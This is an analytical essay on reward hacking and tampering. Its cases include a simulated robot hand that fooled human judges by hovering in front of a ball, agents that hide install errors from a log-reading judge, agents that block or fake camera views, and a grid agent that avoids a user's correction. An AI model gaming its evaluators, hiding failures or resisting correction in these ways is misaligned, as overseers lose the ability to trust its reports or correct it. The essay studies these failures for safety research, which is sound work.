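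More feedback usually protects a learned reward model. The DeepMind post describes an agent playing Pong that settled into hitting the ball back and forth forever after people stopped giving feedback early in training. The reward model overestimated the value of situations that nobody had judged. Leike, Martic and Legg called this reward hacking. Anyone watching the endless rally could have given it a low rating, but the error with the simulated hand came from the people watching, so more labels from the same viewpoint would have reinforced it.

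The method of choosing clips may have made this worse. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, drew candidate clips from the latest behaviour, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Once all the models rated hovering highly, the algorithm would have been less likely to show people clips of it again.

### Whether training rewarded fooling the judge

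The hand tampered under the outcome criterion, since it won approval for grasps it did not make. It also meets the strong form of the criterion, which requires the system's behaviour to have caused the gap between approval and success, because a hand that stayed still would have earned neither. OpenAI gave no success rates, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The incentive criterion is harder to apply, because the hand's position affects reward by two routes:

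hand position → current reward model → reward

hand position → clip → judge's choice → refitted reward model → later reward

On the first route, the reward model overvalues certain positions and the hand moves to them, which is ordinary gaming of a faulty reward function. The second route involves influence over the data that trains the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering when the influence is improper. Their example is a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update that gives it the maximum reward for everything.

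Training does little or nothing to optimise the policy through the second route. Each update changes the policy to raise the total reward under the current reward model. An action gets credit for the rewards that follow it in the same attempt, but not for influencing a judge's later answer and so changing how the reward model scores other attempts. In the paper, the judging, reward-model fitting and policy training run at the same time, so a new label could in principle alter the reward partway through an attempt. But a given action is too unlikely to appear in a judged clip and have the label come back in time to reward it for this to teach the policy much.

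Everitt and colleagues studied a similar but idealised arrangement, in which an agent judges its future by its current reward function. Their test case is a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and a user will correct the error if the agent walks past. The agent can also flip the reward settings itself on two of the tiles.

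- A standard reward maximiser flips the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its current reward function and plans for the effect of later changes avoids the user, in order to keep its present goal, and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current reward function and plans as though it would never change neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

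The hand's training most resembles the last of these. If the comparison holds, the policy had no incentive to influence which clips the judges saw or to resist the addition of the white lines.

Over many rounds, training favours whatever the judges approve of, even though no single update aims at the judges. Hovering arises by chance, judges approve of it, the reward model's estimate for it rises, and hovering becomes more common. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process for judges who see only part of what happens. It proves that with unlimited comparisons, and a camera that always shows the same situation in the same way, the method's best policy is the one that *looks* best to the judge on average. Under that objective, appearing to grasp is a means to more reward, and it works through what the camera shows the judge.

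The incentive criterion gives different answers for the objective that each update improves and the objective that the loop approaches in the long run. The long-run objective is better for predicting what will happen next. If someone had trained a new hand from scratch with the same camera and no white lines, the loop would again have favoured false grasps, whether or not any policy had an incentive to deceive anyone.

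### A picture in front of the camera

Everitt and colleagues classify putting a picture in front of a camera as input tampering, because it breaks the link between the image and what the designers care about.

The hand is similar, since it too is an object between the lens and the scene that makes the image misleading. But Everitt and colleagues also allow for ordinary movement, such as a robot turning its head. A hand has to approach a ball to grasp it and may well have to cross the camera's line of sight on the way, which the designers can hardly have meant to forbid.

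We can compare the two cases by moving the ball and watching the image. With a picture over the lens, the image doesn't change. With the hovering hand, the image changes when the ball moves sideways but barely changes when it moves along the line of sight. The camera could barely detect movement in that direction even before the hand arrived. So if missing depth explains the trick, the hand did not change how the image depends on the task, but moved to a place where that dependence was already weak. If the hand covered a gap that the judges would otherwise have seen, it did change the dependence, and we would need to know whether the designers had allowed for an arm across the view.

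The effects also differ in how long they last. Everitt and colleagues built a second grid world in which an agent can add false diamonds to its own observations, and they compare the false diamonds to little pictures taped to part of the lens. The diamonds stay in the agent's observations wherever it goes, while the hand's effect ends as soon as the hand moves away.

The formal definition doesn't settle whether this case is tampering, because the hand's position could belong either to S, the state of the world, or to Θ, how task-relevant features appear in the observation. The position is part of the task, because grasping depends on where the hand is relative to the ball, but it also affects how the scene looks to the camera. If it belongs to S, the hand merely reached a state that earned too much reward, which Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude from tampering.

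An easy test would have been to render the same episodes again with the hand drawn as a transparent outline, so that it hid nothing. If judges still saw a grasp, the lack of depth was enough to mislead them, and the case would probably not count as tampering under the external mechanism criterion. If they now noticed the gap between the hand and the object, the hand had been hiding it.

Published descriptions of the hand mostly avoid the word "tampering". Krakovna and colleagues list it under inaccurate human feedback, one reason a reward model can fail to capture what the designers want. They discuss reward tampering separately, as manipulation of the physical form of the objective, which may be a reward function stored on a computer or a preference in someone's head. Their example is a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach. By that definition, the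 hand's behaviour was not tampering, because the judges still wanted a grasp and were only mistaken about whether they had seen one.

This classification is weaker evidence than it looks. Everitt, Krakovna and Kumar worked on both the survey and the 2021 tampering paper. The 2021 paper has a category for false inputs, which the survey's discussion of tampering leaves out. The survey also credits the animation to Christiano and colleagues' paper, which doesn't mention the hand. Lang and colleagues instead cite OpenAI's post and say that evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated hand.

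### Moving the camera

OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", and Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "learned to fool" its judge. Both phrases suggest that the policy had some understanding of the judge's position, but nothing OpenAI reported shows this. Trial and error is enough to explain the behaviour, and if the policy received only the coordinates of the hand and the ball, it had no information about the camera. On the available evidence, this case does not meet the internal mechanism criterion.

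The obvious experiment is to freeze the trained policy, move the judges' camera a quarter of the way around the scene, and see where the hand goes. If something in the policy tracked the camera, the hand would move at once to the new line between the lens and the ball. If the policy had only learned a position, the hand would stay where it was, and the judges would see it from the side, hovering in empty space.

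Training would then resume, with the judges watching from the new angle. The hand's old position would start to lose comparisons, and the reward model would gradually score it lower. If the hand then drifted to the new line of sight, that would show that training adapts the hand's position to the camera, even though the finished policy does not. If the hand learned to grasp the ball instead, the result would be harder to interpret, because the new angle might have exposed every false grasp, or the policy might have happened to find a real grasp first.

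The speed of the change would need careful interpretation. For the paper's robots, the reward model fits all the comparisons collected so far, so the older comparisons would keep favouring the old position for some time. The researchers also asked for fewer labels as training went on, and after two million time steps the rate had dropped to half its starting value. A slow response late in training could therefore just reflect a shortage of new labels.

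The test also has to give the policy a fair chance to pass. A policy can't follow the camera without information about where it is, and training with one fixed camera gives the policy no reason to learn what that information means. The experimenters would have to vary the camera's position during training and include it among the observations. It would be a mistake to supply that information through images from the judges' camera, because moving the camera would also change the policy's input, and the hand might move to the wrong place simply because the images were unfamiliar.

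The 2017 hand would most likely have stayed where it was until retraining. In that case, the policy alone would not meet the internal criterion; at most, the policy and the process that trained it would meet it together.

### Deceptive inflation

Lang and colleagues offer a definition that avoids the question of what goes on inside the policy. A judge sees part of an episode, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates the return that the episode deserves. If the estimate is above the true return, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is below, the difference is the underestimation error. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if both of these are higher than under the reference:

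- the average overestimation error
- the judge's average estimate

For the reference policy they use the one that is truly best at the task.

Suppose that holding the ball is worth 10 points and not holding it is worth nothing. The best available policy tries to grasp the ball and succeeds six times in ten. The other four times, the ball visibly rolls away. A second policy always hovers the hand in front of the ball. Judges think that what looks like a grasp is 90 per cent likely to be real, so they estimate that it is worth 9 points. After the researchers add depth lines, the judges can always tell whether the hand is holding the ball.

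| | True return | Judge's estimate | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts, no lines | 6 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hovering, no lines | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Honest attempts, with lines | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hovering, with lines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hovering meets both conditions without the lines and neither condition with them. Without the lines, it raises the overestimation from 0 to 9 and the judge's estimate from 5.4 to 9, compared with honest attempts.

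More sceptical judges would not have helped in this example. If they think an apparent grasp is real with probability p, honest attempts score an average of 6p and hovering scores 10p, so hovering scores higher unless p is zero. Doubt lowers both scores in the same proportion because both policies produce the same picture. Judges who knew exactly which policy they were watching could avoid this problem, though they would hardly need the video. Lang and colleagues show that ideal reasoners with that knowledge would make no error on average.

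Scepticism does work when honest behaviour looks different from deception. Lang and colleagues simulated an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from a judge who sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention a certain package, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. In one setting, the judge considered these explanations equally likely. The trained agent hid its errors, and the judge overestimated its return by 1.5 points on average. When Lang and colleagues made the judge suspicious enough of silent logs, training instead produced an agent that installed the package with normal logging, at the threshold their theory had predicted.

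They also tried a learning algorithm that accounted for what the judge could and couldn't see. It found the truly best policy in three of the four settings where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing messages, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two cases from the judge's choices. The same problem arises when real and false grasps look identical on camera, and the white lines addressed it by making the pictures different.

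Their main theorem is that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation or a second fault called *overjustification*. On average, the judge's estimate minus the true return equals the overestimation minus the underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the estimate and lowers the true return, so this difference grows. Either overestimation rose, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation fell while performance on the task got worse, which is overjustification. A hand would overjustify if it held every ball up to the lens and dropped some of them on the way.

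Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both faults with examples from his childhood in an interview with Daniel Filan (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, 2024). Sweeping dirt under the couch was an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification was carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working while they tried to watch television.

Deceptive inflation is closer to the strong form of the outcome criterion than to the other two criteria for tampering, because it depends on whether a policy widened the gap between appearance and reality compared with a baseline. It also requires the judge's estimate to go up, which partly reflects the incentive criterion and would exclude a robot that lost approval by damaging its own camera. But the definition doesn't cover how the gap arose, so it can't distinguish a blocked view from missing depth.

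Emmons told Filan that the definition is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes", and covers deception that a robot learns by trial and error. One odd consequence is that it could also cover a robot that opens a refrigerator door, if a confused owner concludes from this that the robot has cleaned the whole house. Emmons answered that the definition makes most sense for policies that come out of an optimisation process, because training would settle on opening the refrigerator only if doing so won more approval. The simulated hand's policy came out of this kind of training.

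The choice of reference policy is another weakness. Filan pointed out that a policy can mislead people and still not meet the definition if the truly best policy would mislead them more. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had considered letting users choose any reference policy, but decided that the choice could change the definition's meaning too much. The choice makes little difference for the hand, because judges would correctly give a motionless hand no points. Hovering would therefore still count as deceptive inflation if the reference policy were to do nothing.

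### Video models as judges

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time or capacity to check everything the agents do. It draws on Lang and colleagues' result that a worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favour it by enough to offset its worse performance. In the grasping example, hovering gives up 6 points of true return. The judge's average error moves from 0.6 points too low to 9 points too high, a swing of 9.6 points, which exceeds that loss by 3.6. Even an imperfect view can therefore remove the advantage of a false grasp if it makes the swing smaller than the loss.

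In robotics, a model may now judge the video. *RoboReward* (2026) examines how well models that take in both images and language score robots, and gives examples of mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. In one video, a robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. The final frame showed the monkey held above the towel and not clearly placed on it, but the model gave the robot five out of five. In another, a robot opened a drawer as instructed and got two out of five. The model made similar errors on real robots, including while they were learning from its scores, and the paper warns that overrating failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

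The monkey case resembles the 2017 ball case, since both judges had to decide from a video whether two things were touching. But a wrong score doesn't show that a robot has learned to exploit the judge. It's also unclear whether depth was the problem, because a model can misreport even what is plainly visible. The researchers checked for such misreporting by asking the model to describe the videos in detail.

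An automated judge makes the missing experiment much easier to run. The 2017 researchers would have needed people to compare hundreds of new clips for every camera position. A video model can score the same behaviour from many angles, and a robot that gets a perfect score from only one angle is probably relying on that view.

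## Robots that alter the camera view their reward depends on

People judged the clips of the 2017 hand, but if a program computes the reward from camera images, no one has to look at them. A robot that alters the camera view can then keep collecting reward for as long as it trains. Everitt and colleagues' gridworld with fake diamonds is a hypothetical example, small enough that we can count how much reward the trick would bring.

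### What four fake diamonds are worth

The grid has four rows and five columns. The agent starts in the third row from the top, and the only diamond is one row up and one column to the right. The goal area is in the top right corner, and the agent moves objects by walking into them. It sees only four tiles, above and to its right. The reward function uses the same view and gives reward for each diamond that was in the goal area when the agent last saw it.

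Two tiles let the agent alter that view. Stepping on one places a fake diamond over a visible tile, and stepping on the other places a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The paper's text puts these two tiles at the top of the grid, but its figure shows them in the bottom left corner. The count below uses the figure's layout.

The paper's intended route goes one step up and then right, pushing the diamond into the goal area. The route with the highest observed reward collects four fake diamonds and then visits the goal area. Everitt and colleagues don't add up the rewards, but a reader can do so under three assumptions that fit both routes: the goal area is two tiles by two, the agent stands on the lower left of the four tiles it sees, and each fake diamond covers a new tile.

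| Step | Honest policy | Total reward | Doctoring policy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pushes the diamond into the goal area | 1 | Adds the first fake | 0 |
| 8 | Stands still | 7 | Adds the fourth fake | 0 |
| 12 | Stands still | 11 | Has part of the goal area in view | 3 |
| 13 | Stands still | 12 | Has the whole goal area in view | 7 |
| 14 | Stands still | 13 | Stands still | 11 |
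| 15 | Stands still | 14 | Stands still | 15 |

Each fake diamond takes two moves, because the agent has to step off the tile and back on, and walking to the goal area takes five more. After that, the policy that doctors the camera view earns four points per step, compared with one for the honest policy, and its total is higher from step 15 onward. Its intended reward stays at zero because the real diamond never moves.

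This is tampering under both the outcome and external mechanism criteria, because Everitt and colleagues stipulate that any fake takes the view outside its intended range. The incentive to tamper depends on how long the episode lasts. In a ten-step episode, the honest policy would earn more reward, though the diagram would have the same arrows. To test the internal criterion, one could make the view clear after three fakes instead of five. An agent that kept track of the view would stop at two, while one with a fixed habit would make a third visit and erase its earlier fakes.

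### When the robot needs the same camera

With four fakes in place, the agent sees only diamonds. It can still reach the goal area by counting its steps, because the grid never changes. If the objects and the goal moved between episodes, it would not know where to go. An agent that shares its view with the reward function therefore has some reason to keep the view clear, like the heating controller that relies on its own thermometer. Everitt and colleagues point out that separate cameras remove that reason, because the robot can cover the one that sets its reward and still see where it is going.

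Sharing a camera only helps while the robot still has something to look for. The gridworld agent needs no more information once it reaches the goal area, so it can stay there indefinitely with its view faked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its eyes, which would need a clear view even less. If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes at once and never open them. A robot that earned a point for each clean plate it saw in the rack would have to keep looking. A reward for the absence of something is therefore especially vulnerable, and a shared camera does little to protect it.

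Everitt and colleagues discuss another remedy, computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose the agent has a model that predicts what its camera will show next. To predict well, the model must track the real diamond's position even while fakes cover it, because a fifth fake clears the view. If the reward function read the diamond's position from the model, the fakes would not increase the reward. But the function would have to interpret the model correctly, or the agent could game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

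### Blocking the view

*MONA* (2025) includes *Camera Dropbox*, a simulated game in which an agent can earn more reward by blocking a camera. The agent's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box earns one point and each step subtracts 0.01, so pushing in the second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

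An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera. MONA addresses this by optimising each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects where the action is likely to lead. Moving a box in front of the camera earns no immediate reward, and the later rewards it makes possible no longer count. A reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases under standard reinforcement learning and none under MONA, though it describes a somewhat different game in which the camera also imposes a penalty. According to MONA's own analysis, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

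Both boxes fall into the hole, and each earns the point it should, but the agent has disabled the camera signal that would have stopped the counting. This is tampering under the outcome and incentive criteria if the reward process includes the stopping rule, which seems right because the rule limits the score. It is also tampering under the external mechanism criterion, because the camera's view no longer depends on the hole.

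The same verdicts apply to the robot that closes its eyes. If its designers gave it eyelids to protect its lenses, though, a brief blink is within the intended range. They could deal with this by giving no reward for a frame that doesn't show the floor.

### Moving the camera or the object

A camera on a robot's wrist moves with the arm, so the robot cannot avoid changing the view. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical arm, with a model's assessment of the video as the only reward. They compared their own model, SOLE-R1, with other judges, including the vision-language models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

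When general-purpose models were the judges, most failures had high predicted progress but almost no real success. Robots trained on GPT-5's scores reached a 50 per cent success rate on only seven tasks, compared with 24 for SOLE-R1. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the policies learned to place the camera or the objects so that the judge confidently reported success. In some cases, a model classified an object as lifted when it was only hidden from view.

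The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. The judge hallucinated success in 42 per cent of the failures with GPT-5, 38 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro and 9 per cent with SOLE-R1. These are shares of failed attempts, not the judges' overall error rates. The figures combine results from simulated and physical robots, and they don't distinguish misreadings caused by a misleading camera angle from ordinary ones.

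Schroeder and colleagues addressed this by training the judge, SOLE-R1, on failures. They interrupted simulated demonstrations with random actions, which produced many attempts that went wrong and some that recovered. When they left these attempts out of the training data, robots learned to hover near the target, line objects up without finishing the task, or hide the failure from view. However, a judge that gives low scores when it can't see a grasp may never reward the near misses that a robot needs to learn from early in training.

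A robot that gains approval by changing the camera angle tampers under the outcome criterion. It also meets the incentive criterion, since the angle raises the score by a route that bypasses the object:

decision → camera angle → image → score

The external mechanism criterion is harder to apply to a wrist camera because the camera is supposed to move. Designers could define the intended range of camera angles as those that occur in successful demonstrations. They could also compare the wrist view with a fixed camera's view and treat a lift that appears only in the wrist view as suspect.

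The case that these policies meet the internal criterion may also be stronger than the case for the 2017 hand. They receive images from the wrist camera and an external camera, which seem to be the views that the judge scores, so they have some of the information needed to adjust the picture. An experimenter could test this by tilting the wrist camera in its mount, having included such tilts in training so that the images were familiar. If the arm immediately moved to restore the higher-scoring view, something in the policy would be tracking the camera.

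### Images the detector already misreads

Sometimes the classifier that determines the reward is wrong even though the camera works and has a clear view. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier, a program trained on images of success and failure. The classifier gave a 1.0 probability of success while the object was still off the marker. The arm had moved "in a peculiar way" that none of the failure examples covered.

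To counter exploits, Singh kept retraining the classifier to tell the user's pictures of success from images the policy produced, so an exploit soon became a counterexample. A person also labeled some of the robot's images as successes or failures. With about 80 initial pictures and 25 to 75 of these labels, real robots took one to four hours to learn tasks such as putting a book on a shelf.

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained a physical robot arm to lift and stack objects. People watched recordings and drew a curve of the robot's progress, and a reward model learned to predict the curve. In early rounds, policies often exploited "delusions", the researchers' term for high rewards for undesired behaviour. Annotators drew new curves for those episodes and the team retrained the model,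 usually two or three times per task. The paper gives no error rate. The policies learned entirely from stored recordings, so they could not try out ways of interfering with the cameras during training.

The problem persists with vision-language models. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose during training even though the robot never completed it. To address this, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the model's prompt. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was too optimistic, so it accepted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes, but a threshold would not have helped with Singh's classifier, which was completely confident.

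*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of three, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Training raised the success rate from 17 to 27 per cent, but the robot also failed while opening the upper drawer further more often, in 25 per cent of attempts, up from 14. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by about 14 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The model introduced in *RoboReward* caused the same problem as Robometer.

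Robometer could recognise an opening drawer but mostly couldn't identify which drawer the instruction referred to. A check beforehand would have found little wrong, because Robometer scored a random success from the initial policy higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. In most of those failures, the robot achieved very little. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

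Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting behaviour. Each behaviour's new frequency is proportional to

old frequency × exp(score / β),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to where it started. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. Both groups grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures. The wrong drawer doesn't have to outscore the right one, only the attempts it replaces.

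The researchers tested this reasoning on a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy. They predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, training raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent, and in the other two the rate fell to zero.

They then ran the drawer policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

| Source of reward in training | Opened the requested drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
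|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

This is one of the few documented physical cases, but the learning took place in simulation. None of these experiments shows a physical robot learning to cover the camera used to judge it.

The last row of the table shows the remedy. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulated scene, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, and had Robometer score the new picture. The upper drawer then looked only as far open as it had been at the start. On the initial policy's attempts, wrong-drawer failures now scored 0.19 on average instead of 0.61, which was below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. The method needs a simulator. The designers were also giving the reward function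 an altered image, which would be a clear case of tampering if the robot did it, but the designers decide which images are permitted.

Only the outcome criterion clearly counts the wrong drawer as tampering. The robot opened it in full view of a working camera, and Robometer's parameters were frozen. The incentive criterion requires influence on the reward process, but opening the wrong drawer affects the score the same way as doing the task correctly, through an accurate picture of what the robot did. The external mechanism criterion isn't met because the robot didn't change the mechanism; Robometer already confused the drawers before training began. As with the drifting thermometer, the system didn't cause the fault, although here it learned to exploit it. The stacking results show that training follows the detector's errors, but not that anything in the finished policy tracks the detector.

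Singh's arm is harder to classify because the arm was part of the camera image. An experimenter could freeze the arm in its peculiar pose, move the green object around the table and watch the classifier's output. If the probability of success stayed at 1.0 wherever the object was, the pose had disabled the classifier as thoroughly as a picture taped to the lens would. If the probability fell for most positions, the arm had only found an image that the classifier misread. Read literally, Everitt and colleagues' definition would not count either result as input tampering so long as the camera still showed the object and the marker, because it concerns the images that reach the reward function, and here the classifier is the reward function. But a designer who treats the camera and classifier as one sensor would call the first result tampering.

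## The evolved circuit that worked as a radio

The evolved radio got its score from an accurate reading, unlike the robots in the camera cases, which earned theirs from images that were misleading or that a program misread. The measured signal was present at the circuit's output, but it seems to have come from computers elsewhere in the room. The original account is Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell had set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal.

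### Ten transistors and no capacitors

An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger component values, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it at some expense. Layzell wanted an oscillator with a precise frequency and no capacitors. He supplied only ten transistors, which can amplify a signal or switch it on and off.

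The transistors plugged into the evolvable motherboard, a device Layzell had built with a 48-by-48 grid of wires that electronic switches could connect. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) reports about 1,500 switches and 10^420 possible circuits. Each candidate design was a string of bits that specified which switches a PC should close, and the PC could set them all in under a millisecond. The PC then scored the physical circuit, not a simulation. Besides the usual selection and mutation, the search spliced together strings from two parent designs and carried the best design unchanged into the next generation.

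A closed switch on this board behaves like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance. Layzell knew that evolution could therefore use the switches as components as well as connections. In earlier work on the same board, evolution had improved a circuit's output by closing several switches in parallel, which lowered their combined resistance.

### How the PC scored a circuit

The target frequency was 25 kilohertz (kHz), or 25,000 cycles per second. The PC took a reading every 100 microseconds, during which a 25 kHz signal completes two and a half cycles. At that rate, 25 kHz and 5 kHz signals look the same. To tell them apart, Layzell put a frequency-to-voltage converter between the board and the PC. The converter produces a voltage proportional to the frequency of any signal stronger than 10 millivolts (mV). A 25 kHz signal gives 3 volts, and the maximum output is 6 volts.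 The PC read the converter 20 times for each circuit, which took about 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the target frequency.

In the fitness function, *a* is the average strength (amplitude) of the output and *f* is its average frequency. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings are *f*_min and *f*_max, and *k* is the converter's constant, 3 volts per 25 kHz. For the score to peak at the target, the formula has to use the absolute distance from it:

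fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz

fitness = *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below

The last bracket is largest at 25 kHz and shrinks equally on either side. The ratio *f*_min / *f*_max is 1 if the frequency is constant and less than 1 if it varies. The 60 Hz limit keeps circuits from earning frequency points for mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain.

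The *a* at the front rewards any output, even noise. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that random wiring almost never meets, and Layzell confirmed this in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation. If every circuit in the first generation scores zero, selection cannot favor any of them. With amplitude rewarded, a circuit that only amplified noise scored slightly higher than a silent one.

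Bird and Layzell don't report individual scores, but we can estimate some from the formula if *a* is in volts, like the converter's output. The signals below are invented, but the amplitudes in the last three rows are in the range that the paper reports.

| Output | Amplitude term | Frequency term | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 5 mV, too weak for the converter | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Mains hum at 50 mV | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
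| Relayed signal at 30 mV, averaging 20 kHz but varying from 16 to 24 | 0.03 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| Relayed signal at 30 mV, averaging 24 kHz and varying by 2 per cent | 0.03 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Oscillator at 100 mV, constant 25 kHz | 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.10 |

Amplitude decides the ranking at the start of a run and hardly matters once the converter responds.

### Ten oscillators and some radios

Layzell ran the search 20 times. Ten runs produced working oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 mV. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their target frequencies. How they work is still unclear. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate.

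Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their outputs measured roughly 10 to 50 mV and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell write that these circuits seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn good scores. They don't report how many circuits did this, or whether all ten unsuccessful runs ended this way.

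Nobody had supplied an aerial, so the copper tracks on the circuit board served as one. They were connected to an open switch with an impedance (opposition to electric current) of at least 100 megohms. One volt across 100 megohms drives only ten billionths of an amp, which is too little current to drain away the tiny voltages that radio waves produce in a strip of metal.

The evidence for the high impedance was that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the hand was there and fell if the person was earthed. The circuits were therefore sensitive to electrical effects from something they did not touch, as a very high-impedance input would be. But the hand test doesn't identify the PCs as the source of the signals, and the paper describes no test that does. Putting the board in a metal box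 would have been a good test, since the output should stop if the circuit was a radio but continue if it was an oscillator.

In the *New Scientist* story *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Duncan Graham-Rowe (2002) reported that nobody knew how the circuit "figured out" that a track on the board would work as an antenna. Bird guessed that a single mutation had made it possible to pick up radio frequencies. The fitness function makes this plausible. A circuit that amplifies noise to 9 mV scores about 0.009. If a mutation connects it to a better antenna and its output rises past 10 mV, the converter begins to register a frequency, and the score can jump above 1 in one generation. The search would then copy that design widely, without any understanding of how antennas work.

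### What the retellings changed

Later accounts often describe the radio's signal as more regular than it was. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes a reliable sine wave, hardly distinguishable from that of an engineered oscillator, and attributes it to the clock cycles of other computers. The original paper reports a weak signal of fluctuating frequency and doesn't identify which part of a PC produced it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also calls the nearby PC's emissions "regular".

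Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the hum of a computer passed through the circuit into the attached oscilloscope. The researchers saw the signal on the oscilloscope, but the frequency score came from the converter. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits the work to Duke University, whose website hosts a copy of the paper, but Bird was at the University of Sussex and Layzell had done his doctorate there.

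In their 2026 collection, Dharna and colleagues give the radio a "near-perfect fitness score", but the original reports only that some circuits achieved high fitness. They write that the researchers left out capacitors to force the search towards a non-obvious solution, but the reason given in the original is the trouble and expense of putting large capacitors on chips. They also leave out the ten working oscillators, so a reader could easily conclude that the fitness function favoured radios over oscillators. By the estimates above, a good oscillator scores higher than any radio of the kind described.

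### A short window and an unstated requirement

The radio had two separate faults as an oscillator. Its frequency was unsteady, and it did not generate its own signal. Retellings that describe a clean wave obscure the unsteady frequency.

The score didn't reflect the unsteadiness because the measurement was too short. If the frequency jumped 50 times a second, it would stay constant for about 20 milliseconds at a time, so nine out of ten 2-millisecond windows would contain no jump. The converter may also have hidden some variation. The PC waited 5 milliseconds for it and another instrument to settle before taking readings, and if the converter needed much of that time, it would have smoothed out quick changes.

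Luck probably also helped, because a search that scores thousands of circuits will measure some of them at a good moment. When Layzell evolved a simple logic gate on the same board, some circuits scored well in one generation and badly when the PC scored them again in the next. Measuring for longer, or several times over a minute, would have lowered the radio's score.

Neither remedy would detect a circuit that relayed a steady signal. If a machine in the laboratory had emitted a constant 25 kHz wave, a circuit that amplified it could have passed a test of any length, because its output would have fully met the fitness function's criteria. The only remaining objection would be that the circuit did not generate the signal itself, and the fitness function did not require it to. However, Layzell included the 60 Hz limit to exclude the one outside signal he expected, so he did not want every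 such signal to count.

Bird and Layzell also point to the reward for amplitude, which favoured amplifiers even when their output was noise. That explains how the radios began to evolve, but not their high scores. In the estimates above, amplitude contributes only 0.03 to the better radio's 2.85, so the radio would have kept nearly all of its score if Layzell had removed that term once the converter was registering frequencies.

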